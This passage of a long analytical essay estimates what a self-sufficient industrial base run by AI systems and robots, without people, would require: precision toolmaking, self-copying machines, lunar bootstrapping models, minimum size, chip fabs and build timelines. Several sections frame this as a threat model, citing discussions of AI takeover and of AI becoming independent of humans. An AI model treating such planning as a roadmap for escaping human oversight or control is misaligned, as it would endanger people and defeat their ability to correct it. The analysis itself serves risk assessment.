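A robot's reducers need gears ground to within micrometres, and the machine that grinds them needs bearings and screws at least as accurate. If each machine tool passed its errors on to the next and added a few of its own, accuracy would decline with each generation. If errors grew by 10 per cent with each copy, the tenth copy's errors would be 2.6 times as large as the original's. Machinists have known for about two centuries how to prevent this by making a tool more accurate than the tools that made it.

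### Flat surfaces without a flat reference

Most machine tools have parts that slide on flat surfaces, so a workshop needs a flat reference to check those surfaces against. It can make one from three rough iron plates. A machinist spreads a thin film of blue pigment on one plate and rubs another against it. The pigment marks the high spots. The machinist scrapes these down by hand and repeats the process until the two plates touch all over.

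Two plates that fit each other may still not be flat, since one could bulge and the other could be hollow to match. A third plate rules this out. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the height of the bulge in the middle of each plate, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when their bulges add up to zero, so if every pair fits:

*a* + *b* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0

The only solution is that all three are zero. Suppose the first plate bulges by 10 micrometres. The machinist scrapes the other two to fit it, which leaves each with a hollow 10 micrometres deep. When those two are placed together, they touch only at the rim, with a gap of 20 micrometres in the middle. The machinist scrapes both rims equally until the gap closes, which makes both plates nearly flat, and can then correct the first plate to match. Turning the plates by 90 degrees between tests reveals any twist.

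The English engineer Joseph Whitworth described this method in 1840. It can make plates flat to within a few micrometres using much less accurate tools.

### Screws, measurement and correction

A screw turns rotation into precise movement along a line. To cut one, a lathe spins a metal bar while gears turn a second screw, the lead screw, which moves the cutting tool along the bar. Any error in the lead screw's thread therefore appears in the new screw.

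Averaging reduces some of these errors. A long nut that grips 100 threads at once moves according to their average position, so if the threads' errors are random and independent, the nut's error is about a tenth of a single thread's (1 ÷ √100). Averaging doesn't help if the whole screw is slightly too long. To correct that, nineteenth-century instrument makers measured the error along the screw and filed a matching curve into a metal bar. A lever following the curve turned the nut slightly as it travelled, which cancelled the error.

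Modern machine tools correct their errors in software. A laser measures the tool's true position at many points, and the controller stores the errors and subtracts them. If a machine is off by 50 micrometres but its error varies by only 2 micrometres from one pass to the next, correction can bring it to within about 2 micrometres.

A machinist can also use an instrument to find its own errors. If a spirit level is faulty, its reading changes when the machinist turns it end for end, and half the difference is the level's error. The divisions of a circle must add up to 360 degrees, so comparing them with one another shows which are too large.

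### From castings to bearings

These methods let a workshop start with crude castings and work up to precision parts. The figures below are typical errors in the size or shape of a small part.

| Process | What it makes | Typical error (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Sand casting | Beds, frames, wheels | 1,000 |
| Turning on a simple lathe | Shafts, screws, pulleys | 50 |
| Milling | Slots, flat faces, gear teeth | 25 |
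| Grinding | Hardened shafts, gears, bearing rings | 2–5 |
| Lapping (rubbing with fine abrasive) | Bearing balls, gauges | 0.1 |

The lathe comes early because it can make round parts for the other machines and for a better lathe. Milling adds shapes that aren't round. Grinding can shape hardened steel, which would blunt most cutters.

Bearing balls end up more precisely shaped than the machine that finishes them. Thousands of balls roll between two grooved plates with abrasive paste, turning in every direction. The largest balls carry the most pressure and lose the most metal, so the batch converges on one size.

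Chip-making tools need another jump in accuracy. A modern lithography scanner positions wafers to within about a nanometre, which is a hundred times finer than lapping can achieve. A metre of steel grows by about 12,000 nanometres when it warms by one degree, so even a perfect steel frame would need extremely tight temperature control. Makers of scanner mirrors can still measure and correct at this scale, using light to measure the surface and an ion beam to remove material. But this requires lasers, vacuum chambers and special glass, which a machine shop cannot make. A good machine shop could make the mechanical parts of a lithography tool that draws features several micrometres wide, which is fine enough for simple controllers.

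### Toolkits that make some of their own parts

In a series of 1980s books on building a metalworking shop from scrap, the American writer David Gingery showed how little equipment the early steps need. The reader builds a charcoal furnace, casts aluminium parts for a lathe and scrapes its sliding surfaces by hand. The unfinished lathe then helps to machine its own remaining parts, and later those of a milling machine and a drill press. Hobbyists have built working versions of these machines, but they buy the motors, belts, bolts and steel bars, and do all the work themselves.

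The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project in Britain in 2005 with self-copying as an explicit goal. Its 3D printers build up plastic parts in layers, including parts for more printers. The project's web page *Self-Replication* marks two models, Darwin and Mendel, as successes. By a common estimate, a RepRap printer can make about half of its own parts, counted by number and excluding nuts and bolts. For example, a 10 kg printer might have 50 printed parts weighing 2 kg in total, 50 bought parts and 300 fasteners. It would be 50 per cent self-made by that method, 12.5 per cent if fasteners count and 20 per cent by weight.

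The parts a RepRap 3D printer can't print for itself are the hardest to make. Ellery, in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, lists these parts as metal components, motors, electronics and a power source. In 2017, he expected that a prototype printer able to make all of them would be working within six years.

By 2025 his group had a printed motor. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) describes how the team made it with three processes. One printer extruded plastic filled with iron powder for the rotor and frame. A much larger machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory printed the magnets from rare-earth powder and nylon. The coils were the hardest part. Plastic filled with copper developed hot spots at only 3.4 volts, so the team cut ribbons from copper foil and wound them by hand.

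The motor ran at about 700 revolutions a minute but produced so little torque that the team judged it "too inferior for practical utility". The ribbons had to be 5 mm wide to avoid breaking, so only 17 turns fitted on each pole. A second printed motor, wound with ordinary copper wire, reached 54 per cent of the speed of the commercial motor it was modelled on. The team suggests adding wire drawing to the printers. The first motor counts as fully printed only in its shape, because the team bought the iron-filled plastic and copper foil and assembled everything by hand.

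Electronics are further behind. Ellery's group had not yet printed any as of his 2017 paper, and in the Space.com article *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, he expected them to take much longer than the motor. He plans to use vacuum tubes, which need far too much power to replace an AI accelerator.

Marcin Jakubowski's group, Open Source Ecology, is designing 50 machines that a village could build for itself, including tractors, brick presses and machine tools. Some, such as the tractor, work, but others are still only designs. The group saves parts by sharing them between machines. Open Source Ecology's *The 50 Technologies* describes a tractor driven by several 16-horsepower engines, which the village would still have to buy. Used singly or together, the same engines could power machines from 16 to 320 horsepower.

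Dani Eder's Seed Factory Project is mainly a plan. As Open Electronics describes it, a starter kit of machines would make a growing share of the parts for its own expansion and use the waste from one process as raw material for another. A published design like this can help identify missing machines, but it isn't evidence that the kit would grow.

### Metzger's staged lunar industry

Most of these projects try to raise the share of its own parts that a single machine can make. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, instead modelled a whole industry on the Moon that would begin by making machines worse than the ones it started with. They chose this approach because chip-making equipment is heavy. A seed with full closure would have to include that equipment from the start, which would make it expensive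 to launch and tie up much of its capacity in copying the equipment. But an industry that never made its own chips would need more imports each time it grew. They therefore kept the industry small until it could make electronics, then let it expand.

The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tons and draws 64 kW:

| Equipment | Number | Total mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Power distribution and backup | 1 | 2,000 |
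| Chemical plants | 2 | 1,526 |
| Large 3D printers | 4 | 1,276 |
| Metal refinery | 1 | 1,038 |
| Small 3D printers | 4 | 752 |
| Humanoid robots | 3 | 450 |
| Excavators | 5 | 445 |
| Solar-cell maker | 1 | 188 |

This set can make only crude alloys from lunar soil, so its products must be thicker and heavier to be strong enough. Metzger and colleagues assume that the second generation weighs 2.5 times as much as the first for the same work. They compare it to machinery of the 1700s and project that later generations would reach modern technology within a few decades.

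| Generation | What it adds | What still comes from Earth | Relative weight of its machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, crude metals, ceramics, solar cells | All of its machines | 1 |
| 2.0 | Greater output of the same materials | Robots and boxes of electronics | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, simple electronic components | Robots and boxes of electronics | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | Circuit boards, robot frames, larger chemical plants | Chips, and the robots' motors, cameras and sensors (10% of electronics) | 1.5 |
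| 4.0 | Clean laboratories, lithography machines | 5% of electronics | 1 |
| 5.0 | Chips and complete robots | 1% of electronics | 1 |
| 6.0 | Everything else | Nothing | 1 |

People on Earth would steer the robots at first, and the robots would gradually take over. In a base without people, AI systems would have to do the steering from the start.

The model adds a new generation every two years, and its results depend heavily on how fast the early generations grow. If every generation makes as much as it can, rockets have to deliver 41 tons in total, and the sixth generation has about 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 humanoids. If the machines work at half that rate, total deliveries fall to 12 tons, and the industry stays near 100 tons, about the size of the seed factory NASA proposed in 1980, until it can make its own electronics. It ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoids,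 about eight years behind the faster case.

The slower version suits a base without people, because after the first 7.7 tons it needs only about 4 tons of imports, which a stockpile could supply. The results are also sensitive to other assumptions. If robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the faster version needs 83 tons from Earth, unless each generation gets more time. If solar power is available 40 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent, growth falls more than tenfold.

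The model is weakest on chipmaking, the step that matters most to an AI base. Metzger and colleagues set the percentages of locally made electronics as targets rather than calculating them from a list of chip-making machines. They allow 80 tons for construction equipment and 10 tons of metal for the clean laboratories, but give no parts list for a lithography machine or its suppliers. They expect that robots will eventually build lithography machines as easily as people do. Their early chips would be much cruder than Earth's, which might be good enough for a lunar excavator but not for an AI data centre. The model is therefore better evidence for the order in which a base should learn to make things than for the model's starting mass of 7.7 tons.

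### The Autofac and a probe that copies itself in part

The Autofac is an unbuilt design that an engineer posted on an online forum. It would be a metal box one metre across, weighing 50 kg and containing robot arms and miniature machine tools. It would turn a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts into another Autofac in about five weeks. An AI model in a distant data centre would control it.

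The five-week figure starts from the designer's estimate that one machinist would need a year to make every machine in a full-sized shop. Shrinking the shop to a fifth of its size cuts this to a fifth, because the tools have less distance to cover at the same cutting speed. Working day and night divides the time by four, and allowing for clumsy robots doubles it, which leaves a tenth of a year. The estimate for a full-sized shop is plausible, but some of the work, such as finding out why a cutter broke, takes as long in a small shop as in a large one.

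By weight, the Autofac's inputs are 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricants and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including the electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. The designer scaled these shares from the American economy instead of adding up the parts of a finished design. The last 2 per cent is about a kilogram per copy, so a stockpile of 1,000 tons could supply a million copies. But to reach closure, the base would have to make those items itself, along with the steel castings and the data centre.

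Critics doubted both the machines and their control. One had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining. Its robotic cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to deal with the rest. Another said specialists had good reasons for choosing the plastics and carbide cutters that the Autofac would do without. The designer replied that machinists used to cut steel with hardened steel, and that the Autofac could soften a worn cutter, reshape it and harden it again. That would work, but slowly, because plain steel cutters cut mild steel at roughly 10 metres a minute, while carbide can exceed 150.

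*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a spacecraft that would copy part of itself using material from asteroids. It would extrude a paste of metal powder and binder into parts, then heat them until the metal fused. For each 70 kg copy, the probe would make 47 kg and bring the other 23 kg from Earth, including chips, sensors, radios and solar cells. Borgue and Hein thought a probe like this could be built within ten years, but their paper is a concept study that leaves most of the copying process for later work.

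They describe the probe as about 70 per cent self-copying. That seems too high, because the 47 kg includes all of the printer and mining equipment, while another of their tables lists the wiring and electrical parts of both among the supplies from Earth. The percentage also makes copying look more useful than it is. Almost all of the 47 kg is equipment for making more probes, and most of what the probe needs for exploring is in the 23 kg. A probe without the copying equipment would weigh only 25 kg, so each copy saves little weight. It would take about 17 copies to reduce launch costs, or four if the probe were 90 per cent self-copying.

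### A few general machines or many special ones

The Autofac and the probe are examples of what Freitas and Merkle call unit replication, in which one machine makes a complete copy of itself. In what they call unit growth, which is how world industry works, no machine can copy itself, but the specialised machines in a factory can together make more machines of every kind.

General-purpose machines keep the base small by reducing the number of different machines it has to make. A lathe can make thousands of different parts, and Open Source Ecology fits a blade to its tractor instead of building a separate bulldozer. But a general-purpose machine needs its tools and settings changed between jobs, and it usually makes each part more slowly than a specialized one.

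Metzger's first set of lunar machines shows how much speed can matter:

replication time = mass of the copy ÷ mass produced per year

The copy weighs about 19 tons (7.7 × 2.5) because of the poor alloys. Suppose all eight printers, or eight casting stations in their place, run for 70 per cent of the year.

| Method | Output per machine | Total output per year | Replication time |
|---|---|---|---|
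| 3D printing at the commercial speed Metzger and colleagues cite | 0.1 kg an hour | 4.9 tons | 3.9 years |
| Faster 3D printing | 0.5 kg an hour | 25 tons | 9 months |
| Casting in printed moulds | 1 kg an hour | 49 tons | 5 months |

These times don't include assembly or making the moulds. Metzger and colleagues find that a generation could take up to ten years at the slowest speed. Adding printers helps less and less, because the base has to copy those too. A 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour for 70 per cent of the time needs about six months to print its own weight (the paper gives three months, which doesn't match its own figures). With the heavier alloys it would need 15 months, and adding more printers could not bring the replication time below that.

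As with robot parts, moulds save time only if the base needs enough copies of a part. Suppose printing a mould takes as long as printing ten parts, and casting a part takes a tenth as long as printing it. Casting is then quicker overall only if the base needs at least 12 copies.

The example base would use both general and special machines. Its 100,000 robots need about 1.8 million reducers a year, half of them for repairs. If a special grinding line finished each reducer in 10 minutes of machine time, 38 grinders running 8,000 hours a year would be enough. If general machines took five hours per reducer, the base would need about 1,100 of them running the same hours. The base replaces only a few pumps and furnace doors each year, so building special machines to make them would make little sense.

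*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) simulates a combination of the two approaches. Four general-purpose robots land on an asteroid with a base station and several thousand circuit boards. Over 12 years they build about 3,000 robots like themselves and more than 23,500 simpler machines, which rely mostly on technology from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The simpler machines repeat fixed tasks using mechanical programs and need no chips, so the imported electronics can support many more machines. Each new robot still uses some of the circuit boards, however, and the number of robots stops growing when they run out.

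## How small the whole base could be

Published estimates of the smallest workable base range from a few dozen robots to the entire world economy. Much of the gap exists because the estimates measure different things. Some count people and others count tons or robots. Some cover only the first years, while others have no end date, and several don't require modern chips.

### People, tons and robots

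In 2010 the novelist Charles Stross estimated that maintaining the current level of technology would take between 100 million and one billion people (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, 2010). The upper figure is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. He based the lower figure on the need for specialists. Stross thought civil aviation alone might require half a million people. Even a specialty that needs only 500 people has to train 20 new ones a year, and more to allow for dropouts.

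Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* estimates that 600 million people would be enough to sustain modern industry. It starts with an American population of 400 million, then adds 100 million people abroad who make goods for the United States and another 100 million who work for them. The minimum may be far lower. Marginal Revolution replied that a billion people, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15 per cent poorer than they are now, because poor countries supply raw materials and buy exports.

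Stross's training problem would largely disappear in a base run by AI, since one trained model can be copied as often as needed. The base would still need the specialists' equipment. If half of Stross's 100 million people have jobs, and a tenth of those jobs are in the heavy industries that dominate Binder's robot economy, those industries employ 5 million people. At Binder's ratio of one robot for every four workers, the base would need about 1.25 million robots.

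*Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) gives a much lower number, 110 people on Mars. In its model, this is the smallest group whose members have enough time for all the work needed to survive. For example, a lone settler would spend 5,640 hours per Martian year making metal. In a group of *n* settlers, each spends 5,640 ÷ *n*<sup>0.6</sup> hours, because they share furnaces and specialise. For 110 people, that is 336 hours each.

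The result is sensitive to small changes. At 110 people, the tasks in Salotti's tables add up to about 6,800 hours per person, more than the 5,150 he says are available. The group would need nearly 250 people to fit within that limit. But the limit looks like a mistake, because he derives it from the 10 hours a day that people spend sleeping, eating and washing instead of the 14 that remain. Using the 14 hours lowers the minimum to about 93. Changing the exponent for industry and energy from 0.6 to 0.45, which is within his error ranges, raises it again to about 215.

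Salotti's settlers also have no computers or robots, and would take centuries to develop a modern society. About half of their work is social, such as health care and raising children. By his figures, six robots working almost continuously at a person's pace could do all of the settlers' energy, industry and building work. The model is based on hours of labour and has no minimum for equipment, so it can't be used to tell whether six robots could keep a chip fab supplied.

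Estimates in online discussions of AI takeover vary even more widely. A participant in one discussion proposed starting with a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. Someone in the same discussion doubted that an AI with 10,000 robots could easily survive for more than a few years and eventually make new chips. Another participant replied that the world's existing chips would last for decades. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* says the necessary industry would be comparable in size to the whole world economy, with chip fabs as the main difficulty, but gives no calculation.

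In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra asked whether millions of robots could sustain an AI civilisation with only thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee said no, because the remaining jobs would be too scattered. They would include cutting timber, replacing fibre-optic cables on poles and crawling under buildings to connect them. He didn't know whether the number of people needed would be millions or hundreds of millions. He guessed tens of millions for a society in which AI made the decisions and told people what to do.

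| Estimate | Size | Main assumptions | Imports allowed | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online discussion | A data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots | Can use what people leave behind | Existing stocks | Existing |
| NASA's lunar seed | 100 tons | Trial value, based partly on rocket capacity | No materials, but possibly control from Earth | From a 3- to 7-ton chip plant |
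| Metzger and colleagues, slower case | 12 tons landed, growing to 156 tons and 60 robots | Closure rises in stages | Falling to none | Less dense than Earth's |
| Metzger and colleagues, faster case | 41 tons landed, growing to 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots | Same stages at full speed | Falling to none | Less dense than Earth's |
| Salotti | 110 people | Simple tools and shared work | None after the start | None |
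| Cotra and Lee, AI today | Tens of millions of people | Present methods | None, since it covers the world | Current |
| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion people | A whole society, including schools and airlines | None | Current |
| Crooked Timber | 600 million people | The United States and its suppliers | None | Mostly current |
| *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* | About the size of the world economy | Industry fully independent of people | None | Not specified |

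The two lunar studies support each other less than Metzger and colleagues suggest. The industry in their later study levels off near 100 tons, close to NASA's figure, only because its machines run at half speed, and NASA's figure was only a trial value.

### Counting the workers behind today's AI

Spending by AI companies provides a check on Cotra's guess. After reporting first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the plans at $720–740 billion as of 30 October.

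The price of a server covers wages, profits, rents and taxes all along its supply chain. Dividing the spending by the value an average worker adds in a year therefore gives a rough count of the total labour across all stages, including mining. That value is uncertain because the work is spread over rich and poor countries. Spending of $730 billion pays for about 4.9 million worker-years at $150,000 per worker, or 21 million at $35,000.

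Several things make this count too high:

- AI chips sell for much more than they cost to make, so a large part of the spending is profit and doesn't pay for labour.
- Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all four companies run data centres for ordinary websites and business software.
- Most of the money adds new capacity. Replacing only what wears out would take less work.

The count also leaves out many workers. SpaceX planned $88.1 billion of investment this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Including that investment raises the range to 5.5–23 million worker-years. Counting Oracle, Chinese companies and the daily running of data centres and power stations would raise it further. So would counting the farmers, doctors and teachers who support these workers, though a base without people wouldn't need them.

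Adding more companies can also mean counting the same work twice. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft's total must therefore include some data centres that others build, so adding those builders' spending would count the buildings twice. Adding the payroll of a supplier such as TSMC would double-count in the same way.

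If half of a population works, the original range corresponds to 10 to 42 million people, which fits Cotra's "tens of millions". The agreement is rough, because the range could be too high or too low and nobody has measured the errors. The estimated number of workers is also rising quickly. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would pay for 8 to 33 million worker-years.

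By the same method, the example base's replacement servers cost about $690 million a year, equivalent to the work of only 4,600 to 20,000 people. But the base has to run its own mines, fabs and toolmakers, because it can't hire a tiny share of the world's for a tiny part of the year.

### Adding up the example base

The totals below combine the earlier results for chips, metals, energy and robots. They assume that metal equipment lasts 20 years on average, so the amount in service is 20 times the yearly use.

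| Part of the base | In service | Replaced or processed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Chip fab | One production line | 4,400–9,500 wafers |
| Robots and vehicles | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Steel | 20 million tons | 1 million tons |
| Aluminium | 2 million tons | 100,000 tons |
| Copper | 1 million tons | 50,000 tons |
| Solar panels, using scrap metal | 1,700 MW | 68 MW |
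| Solar panels, using ore | 5,250 MW | 210 MW |

The base would use an average of 340 MW of electricity if it got its metal from scrap, or 1,050 MW if it used ore. It would contain about 23 million tons of metal, 230,000 times the mass of NASA's lunar seed.

The metal total is the least reliable number in the table, because it comes from a guess that the whole base uses 250 times as much copper as the data centre. Among the parts with known weights, a hundred thousand robots of 70 kg each would weigh 7,000 tons, the servers 1,600 tons and the smaller solar field 95,000 tons, mostly glass. Nearly all the metal would have to be elsewhere, in factories, buildings, vehicles, pipes and power lines that nobody has listed.

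World averages suggest a lower figure. Existing products contain about 30 billion tons of iron and steel, or roughly 9 tons for each of the world's 3.5 billion workers. If the base's robots do the work of 400,000 people, the same ratio gives 3.4 million tons, about a sixth of the guess. This could be too high, because the average includes cars and homes, which the base wouldn't need, or too low, because the world's factories run much closer to capacity than the base's would. Cutting all three metals to a sixth would lower the scrap-fed base's electricity use only from 340 to about 260 MW.

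### Computing needs and the smallest plants

Computing alone does not determine the size of the base. Cutting the number of accelerators to a tenth, or 10,000, would reduce the base's power needs by only 40 per cent, from 340 MW to about 200 MW, if the robots and furnaces did the same work as before, because the fab's pumps and filters would still have to run. The smaller base would also need almost as many kinds of machine.

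Expanding the fleet to a million accelerators would raise the base's electricity use to nearly 1,800 MW, most of it for the data centre. The accelerators would need 44,000 to 95,000 wafers a year, at most 40 per cent of the output of a 20,000-wafer-a-month fab. The base could therefore increase its computing tenfold without a second fab, though it would need more of some machines.

The base needs at least enough computing to control its robots. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, each accelerator can run 3.75 brain equivalents, so controlling 100,000 robots would take about 27,000 accelerators and leave the rest for planning and engineering. At 100 PFLOP/s per brain, the top of his plausible range, the robots alone would need 2.7 million accelerators drawing 4,000 MW. The base would then need between half and all of a normal fab's output, and computing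 would determine the size of the base.

The number of robots needed in turn depends on how many plants they have to run. If each plant needed 20 robots, 100,000 robots could run 5,000 plants. If each needed 100, they could run only 1,000, and replacing ASML's 600 main suppliers with one plant each would take up more than half of those. Nobody has counted how many plants a closed base requires, so 100,000 robots could be several times too few. Stross's lower bound, converted to robots above, suggests more than a million.

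A small base needs so little from most plants that a crew of robots could run one plant for a week, build up stock and move to the next. If the plants were close together, the base would need many fewer robots. Sharing crews would help much less with Lee's scattered mines and cables, or with plants that can't easily stop, such as glass furnaces and aluminium smelters.

On the central figures, the smallest workable plants determine how many kinds of machine the base needs, and probably account for most of its metal and robots. Computing needs would matter more than plant size only if controlling a robot took far more computing than Carlsmith's central estimate, or if the chips were much worse.

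### Two sets of assumptions

The base could be almost any size in the published range, depending on what it inherits, how large its stockpiles are, how good its chips are and how long it must last. The table compares two extremes with the same total computing speed as the example base.

The first base starts with a data centre full of new accelerators, a working dam and enough spares for 20 years, and it makes no chips or metal. The spares include 300,000 accelerators, one full set for every five years after the first five. The estimate assumes 500 robots for repairs, with 3,500 more in storage because each lasts only two and a half years. The second base has to last indefinitely. It starts with designs but no equipment, scrap or stockpiles, so the table gives its size once complete. It avoids EUV lithography by making chips like Nvidia's V100, and its busier fab is assumed to draw 60 MW.

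| | Twenty years on inherited equipment | Indefinite, with nothing inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in service | 100,000 | 3.75 million |
| Spare accelerators at the start | 300,000 | None |
| New accelerators a year | None | 750,000 |
| Robots in service | 500 | 100,000 |
| Average electricity use | 150 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Solar panels | None | 15,000 MW |
| Mass | About 7,000 tons, without the dam, buildings and other spares | About 23 million tons of metal |

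The first base needs fewer robots and less metal mainly because it runs for less time and can draw on stockpiles, so it needs no fab or mines. The second base uses more electricity mainly because its chips are worse. With current accelerators it would use about 1,050 MW, but it would have to make EUV scanners or a fleet of electron-beam machines to produce them. Access to scrap would cut its electricity use to 340 MW.

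The first base is close to the smallest forum estimate, and its 4,000 robots amount to a quarter of the humanoids made in 2025. It is also easier than the other base to mislabel as self-sustaining. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, recommends stating how long a settlement can last, rather than calling it "self-sustaining", until it can renew everything it depends on. This base could last at most 20 years, and less if the stored robots' batteries or seals deteriorate first. It doesn't meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI.

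The second base could meet that definition if its parts list were complete. It would contain less than a thousandth of the steel in existing products and use less than a thousandth of the world's electricity. If it needed a million robots, those shares could rise tenfold or more, which would still leave the base at around a hundredth of present industry.

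## How long building the base would take

How long a base takes to build depends on how many years it needs to reach closure and how fast it grows afterwards. Suppose one base takes seven years to reach closure and then doubles every year, while another of the same initial size takes three years and then doubles every two years. After ten years, the first is eight times its original size and the second is about 11 times. The first catches up only in year 11. The growth rate hardly matters for a base that only has to maintain itself.

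A long-run growth rate is a poor guide to the first years because it assumes that every industry already exists in the right proportion. Delays also do less harm after closure than before it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an average wait of two years before new buildings become productive cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year. The economy still doubles every 17 months because other buildings are always nearing completion. A base that is still building its first fab has no other fab to rely on, so a two-year delay makes its chips two years late.

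### Building and delivery times

The table gives rough times for projects in today's economy.

| Item | Time to build or deliver | Earlier delays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factory | 1–2 years, or six months at best | Permits |
| Chip fab | 3–5 years, including starting production | Permits, choosing a site |
| EUV scanner | 12–18 months from order | None |
| Polysilicon plant | 1–3 years | Permits |
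| Large power transformer | 2–4 years from order | None |
| Mine | 2–3 years | Often more than ten years of exploration, studies and permits |
| Long power line | 2–3 years | Often ten years of planning and permits |

The fastest time for an ordinary factory is 168 days, for Tesla's car plant in Shanghai. The fab figure comes from the consultant Ondrej Burkacky, quoted in *Semiconductor shortage will likely last until 2025, expert claims* (Bathgate, 2022). The Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives "several years". TSMC's recent fabs are near the lower end of Burkacky's range. Its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took just under three years from the start of construction to volume production, and its first in Arizona took about three and a half. The scanner figure comes from a forum post, *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, not from ASML.

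A base without people would avoid some of these delays. The SunZia power line in the American Southwest took about 17 years to plan and permit before construction began in 2023, and machines would need no permits. Delivery times also include waiting behind other customers. A base with its own scanner factory would avoid that wait, but it would still need time to polish the mirrors.

### The longest path for the example base

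To find the shortest possible building time, a planner lists each job and the jobs that must finish before it starts. The chain of jobs with the longest total time is the critical path, and speeding up any other job does not change the finishing date.

In the plan below, people supply the example base with its designs and first set of fab machines. The base reaches closure when a scanner it built produces working chips. The scanner represents every type of fab machine. The times are assumptions based on the table above. Slack is how late a job can finish without delaying the whole plan.

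| Job | Starts after | Years needed | Finished by year | Slack (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare site and power | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deliver first fab machines | – | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Construct fab building | Site | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Build wafer and chemical plants | Site | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Build factories for scanner parts | Site | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Open mines and refineries | Site | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
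| Install fab machines | Fab building, delivery | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Adjust the process until chips work | Installation, wafer and chemical plants | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Build a scanner | Working chips, scanner-parts factories, mines | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Make working chips with it | New scanner | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The critical path takes seven years. It runs from the site to the fab, then to the fab's first working chips, and finally to the home-made scanner. Robots are not on this path because a robot factory can take less than a year to build.

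Building the first scanner with bought chips and metal, instead of waiting for the base to make its own, is the biggest easy time saving and cuts the total to 5.5 years. Taking over a working fab would then save no more time, because the scanner-parts factories take just as long to start up. If the base took over those factories as well, it could finish in four years, when the mines would be ready. Using scrap could shorten that further.

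If the chips and metal are bought, halving the construction time for the site, buildings, plants and mines would cut the total only from 5.5 years to 4.5. The saving would be three months larger if the finished fab didn't have to wait for its first scanners. Most of the remaining time would be spent adjusting the chip process and building and testing the scanner, which extra construction robots can't speed up.

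Seven years is optimistic for a base that has to start from nothing, because the plan assumes every job succeeds the first time. A late part from any one of hundreds of suppliers could hold up the scanner. The plan also assumes the base starts with the necessary know-how. ASML took eight years to get from its one-watt EUV prototype to a 250-watt source, and a base that had to repeat that work would need much longer than the three and a half years the plan allows for the scanner-parts factories and the first scanner.

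### People as the first workforce

The plan needs people at the start, and AI might make them much more productive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth of automated industry into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones. In the second, robots replace those workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things at the atomic scale.

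Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains:

- AI advice brings average workers closer to the best ones, which doubles output.
- Better planning brings average firms up to the level of the top firms, which triples it.
- People whose office jobs AI has taken over move into manual work, which doubles it again.

The product is 12, which they round to 10. A forum version, *The industrial explosion*, adds that this could happen "within a few years".

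Multiplying the gains probably counts some of them twice, since top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. These firms may also have better equipment, which advice can't provide. More skilled operators won't get ten times as many wafers through a scanner that already runs day and night. A tenfold gain therefore looks too high for chipmaking, though well-directed crews could build plants and find faults faster. The base would still depend on people throughout this stage.

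For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long it would take to double the number of robots, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. The world's most recent doubling took six years. They use two methods:

1. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Skilled AI control might make factories two to four times as productive, which brings the estimate to a year or less.
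2. A $100,000 robot that works day and night, at twice an average worker's pace, does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Building new factories that fast would be very expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Removing the cost of human planning and design lowers it again to about one.

They trust the first method more and describe the whole note as rough. They expect the doubling time to halve after the number of robots has doubled one to five more times, as makers learn to build them more cheaply. For the third stage, they use living things as a guide to how short the doubling time could get. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

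These growth rates all assume an industry that can already copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar also expect that producing millions of robots would take years, even after someone had built a perfect one.

### Binder's model of the transition

The second article in Binder's series is about the early years, specifically how long an economy like America's would take to double after robots and AI replaced all its workers, if production methods stayed the same. The main delay comes from the economy making too many consumer goods and too few machines and metals.

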